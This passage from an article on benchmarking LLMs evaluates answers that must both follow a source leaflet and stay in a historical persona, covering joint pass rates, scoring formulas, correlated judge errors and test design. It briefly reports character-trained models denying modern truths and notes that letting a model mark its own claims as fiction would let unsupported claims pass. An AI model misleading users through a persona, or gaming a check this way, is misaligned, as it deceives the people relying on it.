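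The image results are higher than they would be if the two checks were unrelated, because one mistake often causes an answer to fail both. In one example, a model names the wrong genus for a butterfly, which omits the essential fact and contradicts it. The citation result is almost at its maximum because HalluHard's instructions require the judge to fail a claim's content if its source is false.

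Failures of faithfulness and persona adherence may overlap much less. Marsh's invented flask of rum fails only on faithfulness, and "As an AI model, I can confirm that the tower is granite" fails only on persona. If most failures are like these, the joint pass rate will be close to its minimum.

A model can score higher than another on every separate measure but lower on the joint one. GPT-5 mini scored higher than GPT-5.1 on avoiding contradictions (65.1% versus 65.0%) and on coverage (58.8% versus 58.3%), yet fewer of its answers passed both checks (41.5% versus 41.8%). These gaps are far too small to show which model is better.

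These limits hold only if both scores come from the same answers. If the 70% comes from a document test without a persona and the 80% from a persona test without a document, the joint pass rate on the combined task could be anything. Adding a persona can change how the model handles the document, and adding a document can change how it handles the persona. Adding a role similarly lowered every model's score on following constraints by 17 to 30 points in Ji and colleagues' study. If the combined prompt lowered Marsh's faithfulness to 50% and his persona adherence to 60%, between 10% and 50% of answers would pass both checks. With easier questions, the joint pass rate could also rise above 70%.

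### Four formulas, four rankings

The choice of formula can matter as much as the scores. The table shows four ways of combining the same three scores for three invented models. All values are percentages.

| Model | Faithful | In persona | Addresses the question | Mean | Harmonic mean | Triangle area | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 75 | 75.0 | **74.8** | **56.2** | 35 |
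| B | 95 | 60 | 65 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 52.6 | **55** |
| C | 100 | 100 | 30 | **76.7** | 56.3 | 53.3 | 30 |

The models rank in a different order under each formula. C addresses the question in only 30% of its answers, but its two perfect scores still put it first on the mean, which the FACTS suite and PersonaGym both use. It ranks last on the harmonic mean, which PICon uses within two of its scores.

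The triangle area is PICon's overall measure. If the scores are *a*, *b* and *c*, each between 0 and 1, the area as a share of the largest possible triangle is:

Triangle area = (*ab* + *bc* + *ca*) ÷ 3

On a radar chart of three scores, a model with two perfect scores gets a third of the maximum area even if its third score is zero. With four or more scores, the area also depends on the order of the axes. Scores of 100, 100, 50 and 50 fill 56% of the chart when the two high scores are next to each other and 50% when they are opposite.

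B has the highest joint pass rate because its failures mostly occur in the same answers, while A's are spread across many. This difference cannot be calculated from the separate scores alone. For a museum that wants as many fully acceptable answers as possible, B is the best choice, although it comes last on two of the other three measures.

The joint pass rate also has problems, because it counts a lapse in Marsh's tone the same as a wrong date, and adding a criterion can lower it but never raise it. Five criteria with pass rates of 90% each could have a joint rate as low as 50%. Scores on a scale, such as PersonaGym's 1 to 5, also need a cut-off, and setting it at 4 instead of 3 could change the ranking. A more informative report would give the share of answers that are both faithful and in persona, only faithful, only in persona, and neither.

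Weighted formulas are even harder to interpret. *The Cost of Knowing* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) subtracts a penalty for computing use from a factuality score. A system that made four attempts and kept the best scored higher on factuality than a system that used less computing (0.9169 to 0.9103), but lower after the penalty (0.5169 to 0.5217). However, the penalty is relative to the system that used the most computing in the same match, so a system that runs alone seems to get the full penalty however little it uses. Making one attempt used about a quarter as many tokens as making four, yet both versions lost exactly 0.4 points. The published scores also include a deduction of about 0.4 when the penalty's weight is zero, although the formula should then subtract nothing.

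### When both judges make mistakes

Errors in the separate scores can add up in the joint pass rate. Suppose one judge checks 1,000 answers for faithfulness and another checks them for persona adherence. Each judge passes 90% of the answers it should pass, but also 20% of those it should fail. The table compares the case where the judges' mistakes are independent with one where both judges favour the same fluent answers, so within each row the answers they pass overlap as much as possible.

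| True quality | Answers | Both judges pass, independent errors | Both judges pass, same answers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and in persona | 600 | 486 | 540 |
| Faithful only | 100 | 18 | 20 |
| In persona only | 200 | 36 | 40 |
| Neither | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **544** | **620** |

The true joint pass rate is 60%, but the judges would report 54.4% in one case and 62.0% in the other. The separate scores would be the same in both cases, at 69% for faithfulness (the true value is 70%) and 76% for persona adherence (the true value is 80%). Two equally good models could therefore score almost eight points apart because the answers the judges pass on each measure overlap more for one model than for the other. The higher figure is closer to the truth here only because wrong passes and wrong failures mostly cancel, and 80 of the 620 answers that pass should have failed.

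Some evidence suggests that real judges share errors. Tamber and colleagues combined three LLM judges by majority vote on FaithBench. Their individual balanced accuracies were 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5%, and the vote reached 80.7%. The best single judge, o3-mini, reached 84.0%. If the three judges' errors were independent and each judge was equally accurate on good and bad summaries, the vote should have reached about 86%. Unequal accuracy on the two kinds of summary could explain part of the shortfall, but shared mistakes are a likely cause.

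The published results for FACTS Grounding don't show how often its judges wrongly pass the same answers. On the 68 ungrounded answers in its test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly passed 35 and GPT-5 wrongly passed 22. Both judges would pass about 11 of the 68 if their errors were independent, and 22 if Gemini 2.5 Flash also passed every ungrounded answer that GPT-5 did.

Style is an especially unreliable criterion in a joint test. In Ji and colleagues' study, human raters agreed well with the judge on whether an answer adopted the role's perspective, but poorly on whether its tone suited the task and stayed consistent. If a joint test failed Marsh for not being gruff enough, that verdict would therefore be uncertain. The best safeguard is to have people label a sample of each model's answers on all the criteria, then measure how often the judges get the combined verdict wrong.

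### Which reference takes precedence?

For some questions, no direct answer can pass every criterion. For instance, no date for the tower matches both the misprinted leaflet and the building records. If 20 of 100 questions contain such conflicts, a model that always gives one direct answer can't have a joint pass rate above 80%.

The test's designers therefore need to decide in advance which reference to use for each kind of claim. For the museum, they could check claims about the station against the leaflet, Marsh's life and manner against the persona description, and anything else against the historical record. Marsh could also point out the conflict, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and stay in character by saying, "The leaflet has it as 1874, sir, but I always heard 1847."

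Beliefs from the character's own time also need a rule. In 1890, many people still blamed malaria on bad air, so the rule should say whether Marsh defends that belief or gives it up when a visitor objects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models often retract such beliefs while staying in character. After simple fine-tuning on a persona, models defended the period's false beliefs 14% of the time. A deeper form of character training raised this to 62% for Llama 3.3 70B and 42% for Qwen 3 8B.

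The deeper training also raised the rate at which the Llama model denied modern truths by 37.5 percentage points. This may be an improvement for a historical drama, but it's a risk for a museum whose visitors might believe Marsh. Without a rule for which criterion takes precedence, a persona judge could fail him for retracting the belief and a factual judge could fail him for defending it.

### Marking what belongs to the fiction

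A fact-checker can't verify that Marsh's wife died in the winter of 1882, and it shouldn't try to, because the date is an invented detail that adds to the character. The persona description establishes only that he is a widower. Such a claim should pass unless it contradicts the description or something Marsh has already said.

The flask of rum is different because it concerns the tower, which is real, so a visitor could repeat the story as local history. A reasonable rule is to treat claims about the character's private life as fiction and to require support for claims about real places, people and events. The museum could still allow invented stories about the tower if it labelled them outside Marsh's speech, for example with a note on the screen.

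The test's designers should write these rules before seeing any answers. If the test let the model label its own claims as fictional, any unsupported claim could pass as part of the story.

### Testing with and without each part

The most direct way to learn how persona and source affect each other is to ask the model the same questions with neither, with only the source, with only the persona, and with both. Judges would check every answer against both the leaflet and the persona description, even when the model had not seen one or both. The percentages below are invented.

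| What the model receives | Faithful to the leaflet | In persona | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Leaflet only | 85 | 10 | 8 |
| Persona only | 30 | 80 | 22 |
| Leaflet and persona | 70 | 75 | 52 |

Separate tests would give 85% for faithfulness with only the leaflet and 80% for persona adherence with only the persona, which suggests a joint pass rate of 65% to 80%. The actual rate is 52%. The other cells help to explain the gap, since adding the persona lowered faithfulness by 15 points and adding the leaflet lowered persona adherence by 5 points.

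The scores without a persona are necessary because a model can match a description it has never seen. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested this in simulated story worlds by removing the character descriptions but still grading the models' interviews against them. With descriptions, GPT scored between 91.2 and 96.4 out of 100 for the characters' knowledge, relationships and traits. Without them, it still scored about 79 on each, presumably because the story revealed much about the characters. A persona score of 80 could therefore mean the description made almost no difference.

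Parts of this design already exist. Ji and colleagues ran the same requests with and without a role, and *PersonaLens* (2025) gives an assistant a full, partial or absent profile of the user. A new test would also vary the source and score every answer on both criteria. Adding a condition with an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite colour, would show whether a lower score came from the character or from extra text in the prompt.

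The test should include questions where the leaflet and the historical record agree, questions where they conflict, and questions that neither answers. Real documents would be better than passages written for the test, since *CUB* found that methods for using supplied text often look better on simple synthetic data. The personas also need to match the intended use. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that only 35% discussed whether those personas were representative. In 43% of the studies, the target was an undifferentiated general population. Results for such personas might not carry over well to a museum's historical characters.

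Researchers could test long conversations by reusing fixed dialogues, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did, and asking the leaflet questions at several points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also ran each dialogue with its questions in two orders, which helps separate the effect of length from the effect of a particular question. A simulated user would be more realistic but would make the four conditions harder to compare.

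Twenty-five personas with 20 questions each would require a manageable 2,000 answers per model, 500 for each of the four basic conditions. For a joint pass rate near 50%, the margin of error would be at least 4.4 percentage points either way, and probably larger, because answers from the same persona tend to resemble one another. Meng and Chen deal with this in their PersonaGym comparison by resampling whole personas instead of individual answers, and the same method would work here.

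### The case for separate tests

A developer can't tell what to fix from a joint pass rate of 52%. The model may have misread the leaflet, lost the persona or dodged the question, and each problem needs a different remedy. Cheng and colleagues similarly recommend reading the FACTS suite's four scores separately for the fullest picture and using the average for convenience.

Research on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, supports this view. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. They found that 61.2% of the benchmarks defined their subject as a combination of abilities. They recommend measuring each ability separately and controlling for unrelated skills. In a test of Marsh, for example, a model might fail because it can't follow a complicated prompt, even if it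 can read the leaflet and play the character well.

Separate tests are also easier to maintain. Google DeepMind could replace the judges for FACTS Grounding without changing the persona tests that other groups run. In a joint test, replacing the judge for either criterion would make new pass rates impossible to compare with old ones. Joint questions are also harder to write, because each one has to suit both the persona and the document and have an agreed answer when the two conflict.

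These are good reasons to keep specialised tests, but one prompt can still provide more than one score. The four-condition design also measures faithfulness and persona adherence separately, and the conditions that test only one of them provide the controls that Bean and colleagues ask for. Bean and colleagues also accept that combined measures can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

A joint test would still need evidence that it measures something useful. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of their validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. The museum would need to know whether models with higher joint pass rates make fewer errors with real visitors. If they don't, its money would be better spent on the separate tests.
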